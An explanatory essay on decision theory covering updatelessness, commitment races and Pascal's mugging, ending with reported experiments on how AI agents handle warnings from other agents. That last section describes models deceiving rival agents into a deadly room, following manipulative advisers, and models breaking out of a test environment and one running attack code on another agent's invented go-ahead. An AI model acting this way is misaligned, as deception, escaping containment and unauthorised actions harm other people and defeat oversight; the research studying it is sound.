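*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) uses a game of Chicken to study what an agent should do if it has already committed itself and then thinks of something that would have changed the commitment. Alice's opponent moves first, but it can predict perfectly how she will respond and chooses its best move accordingly. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and the opponent dares, and −10 if they crash.

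If Alice plans to swerve whenever the opponent dares, the opponent will dare, and she will get −1. If she plans to dare no matter what the opponent does, it will swerve, and she will get 0. An updateless Alice therefore plans to always dare.

The opponent then dares. Alice had thought this impossible, and she now considers for the first time that the opponent might be a "crazy" type that dares no matter what she plans to do. Such an opponent need not be irrational, since it might have committed to daring because of an idea of fairness that Alice has never come across. Macé and colleagues also count opponents as crazy if they dare because they have mispredicted her. A 10% chance that a sensible opponent wrongly expects her to swerve would therefore be as dangerous for Alice as a 10% chance of meeting a fanatic.

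Suppose Alice now thinks that, before the game began, she should have given probability p to her opponent being the crazy type. A policy of always daring leads to a crash with probability p and otherwise gets her 0, so its expected value is −10p. A policy of swerving once she has thought of the crazy type gets her −1, because a crazy opponent dares anyway and a normal one dares because it foresees that she will swerve. Swerving is the better policy if p is above 10%.

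| Chance of a crazy opponent, judged from before the game | Value of always daring | Value of swerving after the discovery | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.1 | −1 | Dare |
| 5% | −0.5 | −1 | Dare |
| 10% | −1 | −1 | Either |
| 20% | −2 | −1 | Swerve |
| 50% | −5 | −1 | Swerve |

If Alice's policy is to dare whatever happens, only a crazy opponent will dare, so a dare shows that she is facing one. An ordinary agent would take this into account and swerve, losing 1 instead of 10. But normal opponents will know that such an agent always swerves after a dare, so they will dare too. Alice instead uses p, the probability before the dare that her opponent is crazy. With p at 5%, she dares and crashes. She accepts this because, over all the opponents she might have faced, always daring loses her 0.5 on average and swerving loses her 1.

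The same reasoning applies at the bridge if the men there can predict the traveller. Refusing is again the better policy only if fewer than about 5% of the men are undeterred, so the traveller needs to know how common the sect is, as well as whether this man belongs to it.

### Closed and open minds

Macé and colleagues describe three ways in which an updateless agent could respond to such a discovery. A closed-minded agent ignores it and keeps to its original plan. This is consistent, but clearly a bad idea if the agent's original beliefs left out something important. It can also leave the agent without instructions, as when a traveller who has resolved always to cross a bridge finds the bridge gone.

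When an open-minded agent learns of a new possibility, it asks what probabilities it should have started with if it had known of that possibility. It then works out which policy would have been best from the start, considering only policies that fit what it has already done, and follows that policy from now on. Macé and colleagues call this version "ex-ante optimal", meaning best as judged from the outset.

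This agent still has to find a value for p. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't supply one, just as it didn't in the example of the traveller and the dam. If Alice treated the two types as equally likely, p would be 50%, but Macé and colleagues offer this only as an unrealistic illustration. They think it would be slightly more realistic for her to consider what process produced her opponents. Evolution, for example, might have given some of them a preference for crashing.

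The third agent is open-minded except when that would let someone exploit it. In those cases, it accepts only the policies it would have accepted before the discovery.

### Putting a thought in somebody's head

The exception matters because a normal opponent can also dare. Suppose Alice would set p at 20%. A normal opponent can foresee that if it dares, she will think of crazy opponents for the first time and swerve. So it dares and wins, whereas it would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

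Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if some adversary's best policy involves making the agent aware of something, and if the policies the agent then thinks best do worse against that adversary than the ones it favoured before.

With p at 20%, Alice has an 80% chance of meeting a normal opponent, against whom her open-mindedness loses her 1, and a 20% chance of meeting a crazy one, against whom it saves her 9. On average she gains 1.8 − 0.8, or 1. So swerving is the best policy by her improved judgement, even though most of the opponents she might meet will exploit it. If she always dares, nobody can exploit her, but she expects to lose 2 instead of 1.

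In this example, no policy is both best by her improved judgement and safe from exploitation, so no general rule can guarantee both. These aims conflict when an adversary can reveal something that makes the agent change its policy in the adversary's favour, and the change hurts the agent against that adversary but is still worthwhile given everyone else it might have met.

Macé and colleagues would give up the protection against exploitation. If Alice endorses her new probabilities and wants the policy that is best according to them, she has to accept that some opponents will exploit her. They think the third agent gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. In this example it behaves just like the closed-minded agent, so it crashes into every crazy opponent it meets.

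However, avoiding exploitation is one of the main reasons for being updateless. A threat or a refusal deters people less if they can undo it by doing something surprising. Opponents who know that Alice is open-minded might also make themselves crazy on purpose. If enough of them committed to daring, she would be right to raise p and start swerving. That would give them a reason to commit as early as possible, which could bring back the race that open-mindedness was meant to make less dangerous.

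Macé and colleagues acknowledge that an open-minded agent might sometimes choose to become closed-minded. Other agents may find a fixed policy easier to predict, which makes it a more effective commitment. The agent might also want to use less computation, or might expect that staying open-minded would lead it to beliefs it doesn't now endorse.

### Is it a mistake to give in here?

Setting aside some probability for things she hadn't thought of, like the traveller's catch-all, would have made Alice more cautious about committing herself. A large enough catch-all would have stopped her from planning to dare, but a small one might not have. Suppose she had set aside 3% and assumed that every surprise would mean a crash. Daring would still have been worth −0.3, so she would have planned to dare. When she then thinks of the crazy type and decides that it deserved 20%, she still has to choose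 between the policy that was best at 3% and the one that is best at 20%.

The exploitation may not even be a defect. If Alice had known about crazy opponents from the start and had assumed a 20% chance of facing one, she would have planned to swerve after a dare, and normal opponents would have taken advantage of that too. Learning about crazy opponents late leaves her no worse off than if she had always known. Opponents gain by pointing out a possibility that she would have wanted to take into account anyway.

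This is a good defence if p is accurate. But Alice has to choose p just after her opponent has alarmed her. If the right figure is 5% and the shock of the dare makes her say 15%, she will swerve, and her policy will lose 1 on average instead of 0.5. A normal opponent benefits from this error, so it has a reason to behave as alarmingly as it can. The man at the bridge can do the same with a vivid account of his sect, so the traveller would do better to ask in the village how many ropes the sect has actually cut.

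### When to stop trusting the original plan

Later writers disagree about whether any general rule can tell an agent which discoveries should change its plans. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that every agent faces a trade-off. If it lets what it learns affect its actions, it can respond better to its circumstances, but others may exploit this. The best balance depends on whom the agent expects to meet, and it has to decide before it has learned much about them. Two updateless agents with different starting beliefs might therefore adopt policies that clash.

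Yudkowsky replied to Soto that an updateless agent doesn't need to fear information, because it can learn anything and then react as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that this doesn't remove the difficulty, since the past self still has to decide which reactions to want. This seems right, because Alice's past self had never thought of crazy opponents and so couldn't have had any wishes about them.

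Another reader argued for open-mindedness. If the agent knows of a specific reason why others would punish it for being open-minded, it can take that reason into account and may decide to stick to its plan. If it knows of no such reason, it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness will do more harm than good.

Demski gives a different argument for revising a plan. The beliefs behind it may have been bad, and a "prior reason" is not the same as a "good reason". Imagine an agent that starts out thinking it has a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World, where lizards reward anybody whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. The agent finds itself on Earth. If the lizards' rewards would have been large enough, a strictly updateless agent will turn down Omega's offers forever for the sake of those rewards, even though it now knows it will never meet the lizards.

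Demski also imagines that Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. A strictly updateless agent pays every time. Demski suggests that an agent might instead stay updateless about a fact for a while but eventually accept it and stop paying. He offers this to show what strict updatelessness lacks, and doesn't firmly endorse it as a rule. His example suggests that Alice has less reason to stick to a plan if she would now be embarrassed to have held the beliefs behind it.

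In the discussion that followed, Soto objected that an agent can't tell in general which changes of belief are safe, because others could punish it for revising its starting beliefs just as they could for learning anything else. Demski answered that an agent could accept such offers a limited number of times to get some of the benefit without sacrificing too much. Soto pointed out that the agent would still face the same choice each time.

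Demski also noted that nobody had proved that an updateless agent would keep its decision rule if it could rewrite itself. He thought an agent with a very broad range of starting beliefs probably wouldn't. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched some basic results on when several kinds of updateless agent would keep their rules, in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

### Limiting the damage

If agents can't be sure of committing themselves wisely, they might at least make clashes between their commitments less harmful. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed that an agent could resist influence by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author found a possibly fatal flaw in this argument, and now claimed only that if both sides race to commit and their demands overlap slightly, the proposal might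 still prevent the overlap from causing a disaster.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plan to study changes to agents' bargaining strategies that leave every party better off, whatever their original strategies were. For instance, two drivers might agree to play Chicken in padded cars while making the same choices they would have made in ordinary ones. A crash then does less harm, neither driver gains an advantage, and they don't have to agree about what is fair.

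The arrangement fails if the padding makes one driver bolder. The drivers also have to agree to it before either makes a commitment that rules it out, and DiGiovanni warns that AI systems or the people overseeing them might make such a commitment first. The man at the bridge and the traveller could agree that the man will seize the traveller's pack whenever he would have cut the rope. But a traveller who would have obeyed the original threat might now risk the pack and cross, so the man would have a reason to refuse the agreement.

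## Should an agent act on a threat of enormous harm that is almost certainly false?

A man with a knife can threaten the traveller with little worse than a fatal fall, so the traveller can ignore him if he is unlikely enough to mean it. Another stranger, without a knife, might say that he comes from outside the universe and will kill ten billion people in another world if the traveller crosses. The traveller's transition model includes no such power, and the stranger is almost certainly lying. But if the threatened harm is large enough, even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth might seem to matter more than a shorter journey.

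### The argument for giving in

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined somebody who demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are shorthand for repeated powers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes 7.6 trillion layers high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still. The name comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that people should live as though God exists because the possible reward is infinite, but the mugger threatens only a finite harm.

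Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into an offer. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger can and will keep the promise. The expected return is therefore 100 happy days for the one he gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

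The argument has four premises.

1. The listener's model may be wrong, so the stranger's claim has some probability above zero.
2. The stranger can name as large a harm as he likes.
3. The probability of the claim doesn't fall as fast as the harm grows.
4. The agent should choose the action with the highest expected value.

Suppose the traveller counts anybody's death as a loss of 100, so ten billion deaths are a loss of a trillion. If there is one chance in ten billion that crossing will cause these deaths and taking the road will prevent them, crossing has an expected loss of 100, while taking the road means giving up only 5. The traveller should therefore take the road, even though the stranger is 99.99999999% likely to be lying.

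Each premise is plausible by itself. The first only rules out treating an unfamiliar possibility as impossible. *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates the appeal of expected value by comparing a charity that will certainly save one life with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second charity will probably save nobody, but it saves ten lives on average, and many people would choose it for that reason.

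The traveller might object that one in ten billion is too high. If the chance is below one in 200 billion, crossing is better, but the stranger can then raise the number of victims. Raising the number wouldn't work in an ordinary deal, because larger promises are harder to believe. In Bostrom's story, Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will repay 100 livres at one in 1,000, and the chance that he will repay 20,000 much lower, because he doubts the man has that much. The mugger avoids this problem by claiming unlimited powers, which would make every amount equally easy to deliver.

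Yudkowsky reaches the same result from a formal version of Occam's razor, in which each extra bit of information needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. Suppose the stranger needs 20 more bits to say "10¹⁰⁰ victims" instead of "ten billion". His claim becomes about a million times less probable, but the harm becomes 10⁹⁰ times greater.

In a later essay, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky says that Bostrom's numbers are too small to create the problem, because he would give a random person less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of having such powers. Even a claim about 10¹⁰⁰ lives might be improbable enough to ignore, given how much it takes to describe the stranger's world. But no plausible description is long enough to offset a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰.

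### Penalising claims of great influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested why the probability that a threat is true should fall as fast as the threatened harm grows. If the lives of ten billion people depend on one person's choice, very few people can be in that person's position. Somebody who doesn't know which position they occupy should therefore give themselves only about one chance in ten billion of being the one who decides. Yudkowsky calls this reduction in probability a leverage penalty.

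Suppose the traveller applies it by dividing the original probability, one in ten billion, by the number of victims.

| Victims named | Size of the harm | Expected loss without the penalty | Expected loss with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten billion | 10¹² | 100 | 0.00000001 |
| Ten trillion | 10¹⁵ | 100,000 | 0.00000001 |
| Ten quadrillion | 10¹⁸ | 100 million | 0.00000001 |

The stranger now gains nothing by naming more victims. To make the road the better choice, he would have to produce evidence that is 500 million times as likely if his story is true as if it is false.

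The penalty can also make an agent ignore overwhelming evidence. In Yudkowsky's story, a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of lives tears open the sky to prove his powers. The listener still refuses to believe him, because no evidence a human brain could take in would overcome such a severe penalty. A few days later, the listener rejects a colleague's new physical theory, which fits all the data, because it implies that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants.

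The penalty weakens warnings of ordinary disasters much less. If somebody hears that only they can save a town of 10,000 people from a cracked dam, the penalty is a factor of 10,000. Four independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false, are enough to cancel it. A watchman who holds the keys to the sluice already has most of the evidence he needs that the town depends on him.

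Yudkowsky noted that if a torn sky is a billion times as likely when the mugger is honest, paying saves a billion lives in expectation, however many the mugger promised. The listener would then pay while remaining practically certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky found this odd, and said that if he really saw the sky open, he would conclude that his original probability had been a mistake. He thought the leverage penalty, combined with the penalty for complexity, was the best answer available, but called the problem open.

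A reader also points out, in the discussion of *Tactics against antipascal mugging*, that the penalty depends on the number of people affected, so a mugger could avoid it by threatening to make a single person suffer with unimaginable intensity.

### Limiting how bad a harm can be

The stranger can name any number of victims, but an agent might hold that there is a limit to how bad their deaths can be. If no loss can exceed 50 billion units, a one-in-ten-billion chance of the worst possible loss is an expected loss of at most 5 units, and the traveller has no reason to prefer the road.

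On the traveller's scale, however, 50 billion units is only 500 million deaths. An agent with this limit has as much reason to act on a warning of a plague that would kill 500 million people as on an equally probable warning of one that would kill eight billion. With a higher limit, the agent would treat the larger plague as worse, but it would also give in to this mugger.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, are especially sceptical of a limit on how bad harms can be in total, since extra years of bad life don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. Such a limit can also make today's choices depend on events that nobody can change. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, counts this among the problems with refusing to pursue tiny chances of vast value, and mentions events in ancient Egypt. If enough people suffered there, the total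 harm might already be so close to the limit that a plague today would add little to it.

An artificial agent might adopt a limit deliberately. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a hypothetical AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips, and a mugger who threatens to eradicate paperclips across the universe. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the threat is real might make the system give in, so it might change its own goals to make itself immune to such threats. But it would then give less weight to a real threat to its paperclips.

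### Ignoring very small probabilities

Some philosophers reject the premise about expected value and say an agent may treat outcomes below some threshold of probability as impossible. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, which Beckstead and Thomas quote. If the threshold is one in 100,000, the traveller can ignore the stranger no matter how many victims he names.

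An agent using the same threshold would also consider it safe to cross a street without looking. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives a rough estimate of eight in a million for the risk of each such crossing. That is below the threshold, but somebody who crossed this way once a day for 70 years would have about an 18% chance of an accident.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that people should judge the whole policy instead of each act. The lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, which is large enough to justify always wearing a seatbelt. This approach works well for habits but is harder to apply to warnings of rare disasters, because a listener may hear 1,000 different warnings, each with a one in a million chance of being true. The chance that at least one is true is about 1 in 1,000, but a listener who considers them separately will prepare for none.

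Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that an agent that ignores risks below the threshold is indifferent between two such risks, even if one is much more likely or its outcome would be far worse. It wouldn't spend a penny to remove a 1 in 200,000 chance of a city being destroyed.

Beckstead and Thomas show that any rule for resisting tiny chances of vast gains has a similar difficulty. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and has a 99.9% chance of working. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. Anyone who prefers the original ticket must either turn down one of the swaps or deny that a series of improvements leads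 to something better.

The paradox also applies to harms. Suppose an agent can repeatedly exchange a risk for one that is 0.1% more likely but a tenth as bad. After about 23,000 exchanges, a one-in-ten-billion chance of a sufficiently vast harm becomes a certain loss of 5. An agent that won't pay the mugger must reject at least one of these exchanges.

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) offers a weaker rule than maximising expected value. The rule requires an agent to prefer one option over another only if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Tarsney proves that if the agent is uncertain enough about how much value the world contains whatever the agent does, this rule recovers much of the usual advice about risk. The rule doesn't require the agent to act on small enough probabilities of extreme payoffs.

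Under this rule, the traveller may be free to choose either route. A summary of Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a similar middle position, in which agents may accept or refuse such gambles. That seems a reasonable response to the mugger, but it also leaves people free to ignore a true warning of a sufficiently improbable disaster.

### Opposite claims and further muggers

If the stranger might kill ten billion people because the traveller crosses, he might also kill them because the traveller obeys. Critics of Pascal's original wager make a similar point when they imagine a god who rewards only atheists. If the two possibilities are equally likely, they cancel out, and naming more victims makes no difference. On this view, the traveller can accept that the stranger may have his powers without taking that as a reason to obey him.

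Yudkowsky objects that the two probabilities would have to balance almost exactly. With ten billion victims and a one-in-ten-billion chance of a massacre after crossing, obeying is better if the chance after obeying is more than 5% lower. With ten trillion victims, a difference of 0.005% is enough. One reader of his first essay thought the stranger's words would tip the balance, because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another answered that a being from outside the universe might not behave like people. That is a reason to be unsure which probability is higher, but it doesn't make them equal.

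A listener who applies this reply honestly will rarely dismiss a true warning because of it. Someone warned about a volcano could imagine that evacuating the town will set it off, but earthquakes and escaping gas are evidence of a coming eruption and don't suggest that evacuating would cause it.

The traveller might also refuse because giving in would attract more muggers. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that a commitment to ignore blackmail deals with the threat but not with Bostrom's offer, which involves no threat. Even against the threat, deterrence helps only up to a point. Refusing saves the traveller 5 now and another 5 for each later demand it prevents, so preventing 20 demands would outweigh the expected loss of 100. But the stranger can simply add a zero to the number of victims, so for deterrence to work, the traveller has to refuse whatever the stakes. Under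 this policy, the traveller can still heed a warning about a volcano.

### Evidence that does not come from the stranger

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, compares two gambles with the same expected value. In one, a shifty man asks for pocket change and promises to use a magic spell to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord asks for the same change and promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would walk away from the man but accept the warlord's offer. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but unlike a working spell, it wouldn't overturn anybody's understanding of the world.

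He therefore allows agents to ignore outcomes that could happen only if a model they consider very unlikely is true. They can't ignore an outcome that follows from a theory with a 50% chance of being right, however strange the outcome is. Nor can they ignore warnings of rare earthquakes and floods. But the rule would have allowed Hume's Indian prince, who had never seen ice, to ignore a true warning that frost was about to kill his crops. If the prince could see white peaks in the distance, he would have done better to check the warning by asking what they were made of.

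The mugger offers no evidence for his threat except his word. If he had said nothing, the traveller would have no more reason to worry about crossing the bridge than about any other harmless act. One reader of Yudkowsky's first essay observed that typing "QWERTYUIOP" could conceivably cause vast suffering in another world, yet nobody avoids typing it. The mugger has picked out one such possibility and asked the traveller to take it seriously, which a liar could do as easily as someone telling the truth.

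Suppose an engineer says that a dam has one chance in 1,000 of bursting this year and drowning 10,000 people. The disaster probably won't happen, but the expected loss is 1,000 on the traveller's scale. Water seeping through the wall, the history of similar dams and a second engineer's measurements would all be evidence of the danger even if the first engineer had said nothing. Yudkowsky complains that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any appeal to high stakes, even though high stakes don't make a danger improbable.

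With independent evidence, the listener can also estimate the probability. Without it, the traveller can only guess how likely the stranger is to be honest. If the traveller guesses one in ten billion but the right figure is one in ten trillion, the expected loss is 0.1 instead of 100. In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for such mistakes when he plans for future muggings. Allowing for them doesn't always help. If the traveller thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right, the average is about one in 20 billion, and the expected loss is still about 50.

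A cleverer mugger can use real evidence. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger asks for a pint of beer and cites plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that everyday actions will affect it. The listener can check those facts without trusting him. But evidence that the future could be enormous doesn't show that buying him a pint will improve it. The engineer, by contrast, can show both that the dam is leaking and that opening the sluice lowers the water.

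## How do AI agents treat warnings and false claims from other agents?

AI agents built on language models now browse websites, buy goods and write code for their users, and they often deal with other agents that do the same. Information from those agents may be honest, mistaken or meant to mislead. In some recent experiments, language models disregarded true warnings, and in others they followed harmful advice.

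### A game with one deadly room

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) puts four AI agents in a virtual world with four rooms that look the same from outside. Three rooms hold food and one is deadly. The agents have 35 seconds to talk, then 35 more to vote for the room they will enter. Each vote is final, and everyone sees it immediately.

An agent alone in a food room scores 2. Two agents that share a food room score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. An agent that is in the deadly room or fails to vote scores −1. One agent receives a private message naming the deadly room. In the basic game, the others don't know that anybody has this information.

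Eight models played 392 games, each taking the informed role in 49. The informed agent was told only to maximise its score, but it behaved deceptively in 73% of games, counting silence as deception, as Casey and colleagues do. The rate ranged from 6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Grok 4.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The two Claude models usually proposed sending another agent to the deadly room, while Grok usually kept quiet or endorsed a plan that sent another agent there. Adding that the room was permanently fatal made a substantial difference only for Claude Opus 5, whose rate fell from 100% to 76%.

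### What became of honest warnings

In 79 games, the informed agent was honest and all three other agents received a warning before they voted, for a total of 237 listeners. About half of the listeners voiced doubt by challenging the warning, asking for a justification or wondering aloud whether to believe it. Of those who voiced doubt, 44% entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of the rest.

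About a third of the warned agents entered the deadly room, roughly the same share as if nobody had said anything and the three had each taken a different one of the remaining rooms. Some of the warnings were only hints, but plain ones weren't much more effective. When the informed agent named the deadly room outright, at least one listener entered it in 81% of games, compared with 95% of other games.

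These figures don't show that doubt led the agents into the deadly room. An agent that had already chosen a room might have challenged the warning to defend its choice. Casey and colleagues checked one such explanation, that the doubters had already been assigned the deadly room. Only 15 of the 237 agents had been assigned it, and they voiced doubt less often than the others.

The link between voicing doubt and entering the room also varied between models. Grok 4.6 entered the deadly room 92% of the time when it had voiced doubt and 39% when it hadn't. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such link. Across all warnings in the basic game, true or false, 22% of Sol agents entered a room they had heard was dangerous, whether they had voiced doubt (6 of 27) or not (4 of 18).

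### Was the doubt reasonable?

The listeners had some grounds for suspicion. They had been told that nobody could identify the deadly room by looking, and their instructions didn't mention an informed agent, so a speaker who claimed to know seemed to be claiming something impossible. In a later version of the game, one listener asked a truthful speaker how it knew, accused it of "trying to trick us to take a food room for yourself", and stuck to its own plan.

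Suppose a listener expects to have the north room to itself, and another agent warns that this room is deadly. If the alternative is to share one of the other rooms, the listener should move only if it thinks the probability p that the north room is deadly is above 5/11, or about 45%. Staying is worth 2(1 − p) − p, or 2 − 3p. Each of the other rooms is deadly with probability (1 − p)/3, so sharing one is worth (1 + 2p)/3. The two values are equal when p is 5/11. Before the warning, p is 25%, so staying is worth 1.25 and sharing 0.5.

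Trust here means the probability the listener assigns to the speaker knowing which room is deadly and naming it honestly. If the listener thinks any other speaker would name a room at random, it should move when its trust is above 27%. If it suspects that the speaker may instead be a liar who knows which room is deadly and names a safe one, it should move only when its trust is above 45%. A listener that has no idea anyone could know which room is deadly might reasonably have trust below both thresholds.

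However, the listener could have tested its suspicion by waiting for the speaker's vote, since votes are public. A speaker who invents a danger to keep a room for itself has to enter that room. If it votes for a different room, it has only driven the others to compete for the remaining rooms, including the one it chose. Waiting would have exposed the most obvious trick, but it wouldn't catch every liar. In one game, an informed agent called a safe room deadly while heading for another safe room. When a listener then chose the room that really was deadly, the agent wrote in its private notes that this was "great news for me".

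The warnings were much more reliable than the agents that knew the truth. Of the 327 agents that heard any warning in the basic game, 57 heard one from an uninformed agent, and the room was safe in only 20 of those cases. Informed agents mostly deceived by keeping quiet or by steering others into the deadly room, and Casey and colleagues put only one of the 392 games in their category for false statements. A listener in this game would have been wrong to distrust warnings because of the 73%, and would have had more reason to suspect a friendly suggestion about which room to take.

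### When everybody knows that somebody knows

Casey and colleagues then repeated the experiment, but told all four agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, without saying which one. The informed agent was honest in 229 games, and a listener entered the deadly room in only one of them (0.4%), compared with 88% of the honest games in the basic version.

The announcement filled a gap in the listeners' model of the game, because they could now see how a speaker might know. It also made a false claim to knowledge riskier, since the agent that knew could contradict it. But some of the improvement came from the speakers. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra named the deadly room every time. Clearer warnings can't be the whole explanation, because in the basic game there was still a victim in 81% of games where the room was named outright.

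The announcement that somebody had the information also led to more lies. The number of games classed as containing false statements rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of those 42 the informed agent denied having the information when asked. The announcement gives listeners a reason to ask, and a dishonest agent who is asked directly has to choose between telling the truth and lying.

### Long warnings and short ones

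In another experiment, Casey and colleagues tried to make the informed speaker more honest. The speaker was Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, and the listeners were three copies of Google's Gemma 4 31B. One method was activation steering, which shifts the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty while it runs. The other was retraining the model towards honest answers and away from dishonest ones. The table shows the results for 49 games with each speaker, using the strongest steering.

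| | Original speaker | Steered speaker | Retrained speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which the speaker deceived | 86% | 0% | 6% |
| Games with a victim | 92% | 0% | 22% |
| Warned listeners who voiced doubt | 2 of 20 | 6 of 147 | 52 of 141 |
| Warned listeners who entered a room they had heard was dangerous | 4 of 20 | 2 of 147 | 8 of 141 |
| Public messages from the speaker | 295 | 319 | 154 |

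The steered and retrained speakers were about equally honest, but 37% of listeners doubted the retrained one and 4% doubted the steered one. Casey and colleagues point out that the steered speaker's warnings were longer, while the retrained speaker's were mostly one line. The steered speaker also sent twice as many messages in total, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. If length did help, that is somewhat worrying, because a liar can write a long warning too. People are also easier to persuade with a large number of claims, whether or not they are true.

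Doubt did less harm here than it seemed to among the eight larger models. At least 44 of the 52 doubters stayed out of the room they had heard was dangerous. Eleven of the retrained speaker's games had a victim, but only 8 listeners entered a room they had been warned about, so in at least three of those games the victim wasn't ignoring a warning about the room. The retrained speaker was also slower, and in three games it wasn't honest.

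Honesty left the speaker worse off. The original model had a food room to itself in 80% of games, compared with 27% for the steered model, because listeners who believed the warning crowded into the safe rooms. The speaker's loss is another reason to take such warnings seriously, but a listener can use that reason only if it has worked out what the speaker stands to lose.

### Agents that follow bad advice

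Other experiments have found that language models are too easily led. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models three kinds of task: finding a safe download among websites that carried viruses, choosing the best of four online listings when one was a scam, and picking the one code change that fixed a security flaw. A second model, GPT-5, offered a suggestion at every step. It always had the right answer and was secretly instructed either to help or to mislead.

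Without advice, the models solved about 70% of the tasks. Good advice raised this by 20 percentage points on average, and bad advice lowered it by 41. A model's score without advice didn't significantly predict its score with bad advice. Bad advice lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by 10 points on the coding tasks and 75 on the websites.

The models often failed to reject bad advice, even though they could tell it from good advice when asked. In a modified version of the experiment, Robinson and colleagues had each model rate the suggested action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Bad suggestions received −0.47 on average and good ones 0.54. Robinson and colleagues suspect that training models to satisfy their users has made them too ready to go along with others.

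In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and communicated through a makeshift message board. One agent had reasoned that it should not attack an outside company's systems. Another then posted "GO" with an invented six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and ran the code, though it had no reason to think the other agent could authorise anything.

Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a reminder in the model's instructions that the advice might be manipulative and that the model should follow only advice it agreed with. The second was a program that keeps the advice away from the model that makes the decision. In separate conversations, the program prompts the model to identify the action the adviser recommends, rate how good that action would be, and state what it would do without advice. The program then compares its trust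 in the adviser with the model's estimated skill at the task.

| Change in tasks solved, in percentage points | Reminder | Separate program |
|---|---|---|
| When the adviser misleads | +18 | +36 |
| When the adviser helps | −16 | −17 |

Both remedies therefore make good advice less useful. If every task matters equally, the reminder is worth adding only if more than about 46% of advisers are malicious, and the program only if more than about 32% are.

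The program's formulas explain much of this loss. The adviser's trust score starts at 0.5. If the model gives the first suggestion a positive rating of v, the score rises to 0.5 + 0.25v². When the suggestion differs from the model's own choice, the program follows it only if the trust score is higher than the model's estimated skill. With a skill of 0.7, the rating has to be above 0.89, but the average rating for good advice was 0.54. The shopping and coding tasks involved only one decision, so an honest adviser could not build up trust over time.

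The models' behaviour here looks like the opposite of their behaviour in the deadly-room game, but the situations were very different. The players in the game were openly competing for food, whereas the models in these tasks were told only that the suggestions came from an external adviser. Language models may start with high trust in anyone who appears to be helping and low trust in anyone who appears to be a rival. No experiment has tested this directly by giving the same models the same message from both an apparent helper and an apparent rival.

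### Trust fixed in advance

Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested what happens when someone else sets an agent's level of trust. They simulated a mining settlement in which five agents fetch water and dig and haul ore. The agents were fixed programs, not language models. A speaker told all of them the same falsehood about a load of ore that never existed.

Agents with a trust setting of 0.6 accepted the claim and kept trying to act on it, making between 837 and 961 futile attempts per run over a simulated week. Agents that accepted every claim without checking made about as many. Agents with a setting of −0.5 rejected the claim and wasted no effort on it. The simulation refused all 5,455 impossible actions, so the false belief wasted effort but never changed the settlement's official records.

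The agents believed the falsehood and also had no way to learn from a refusal, so they tried the same thing hundreds of times. An agent that reconsidered after the first few failures would have lost very little. Marsden and colleagues replaced the programs with a language model in a different test, in which another agent had reserved something they needed. The language model gave up after one to three refusals, while the programs tried about 40 times. They did not test how the language model would respond to the false claim.

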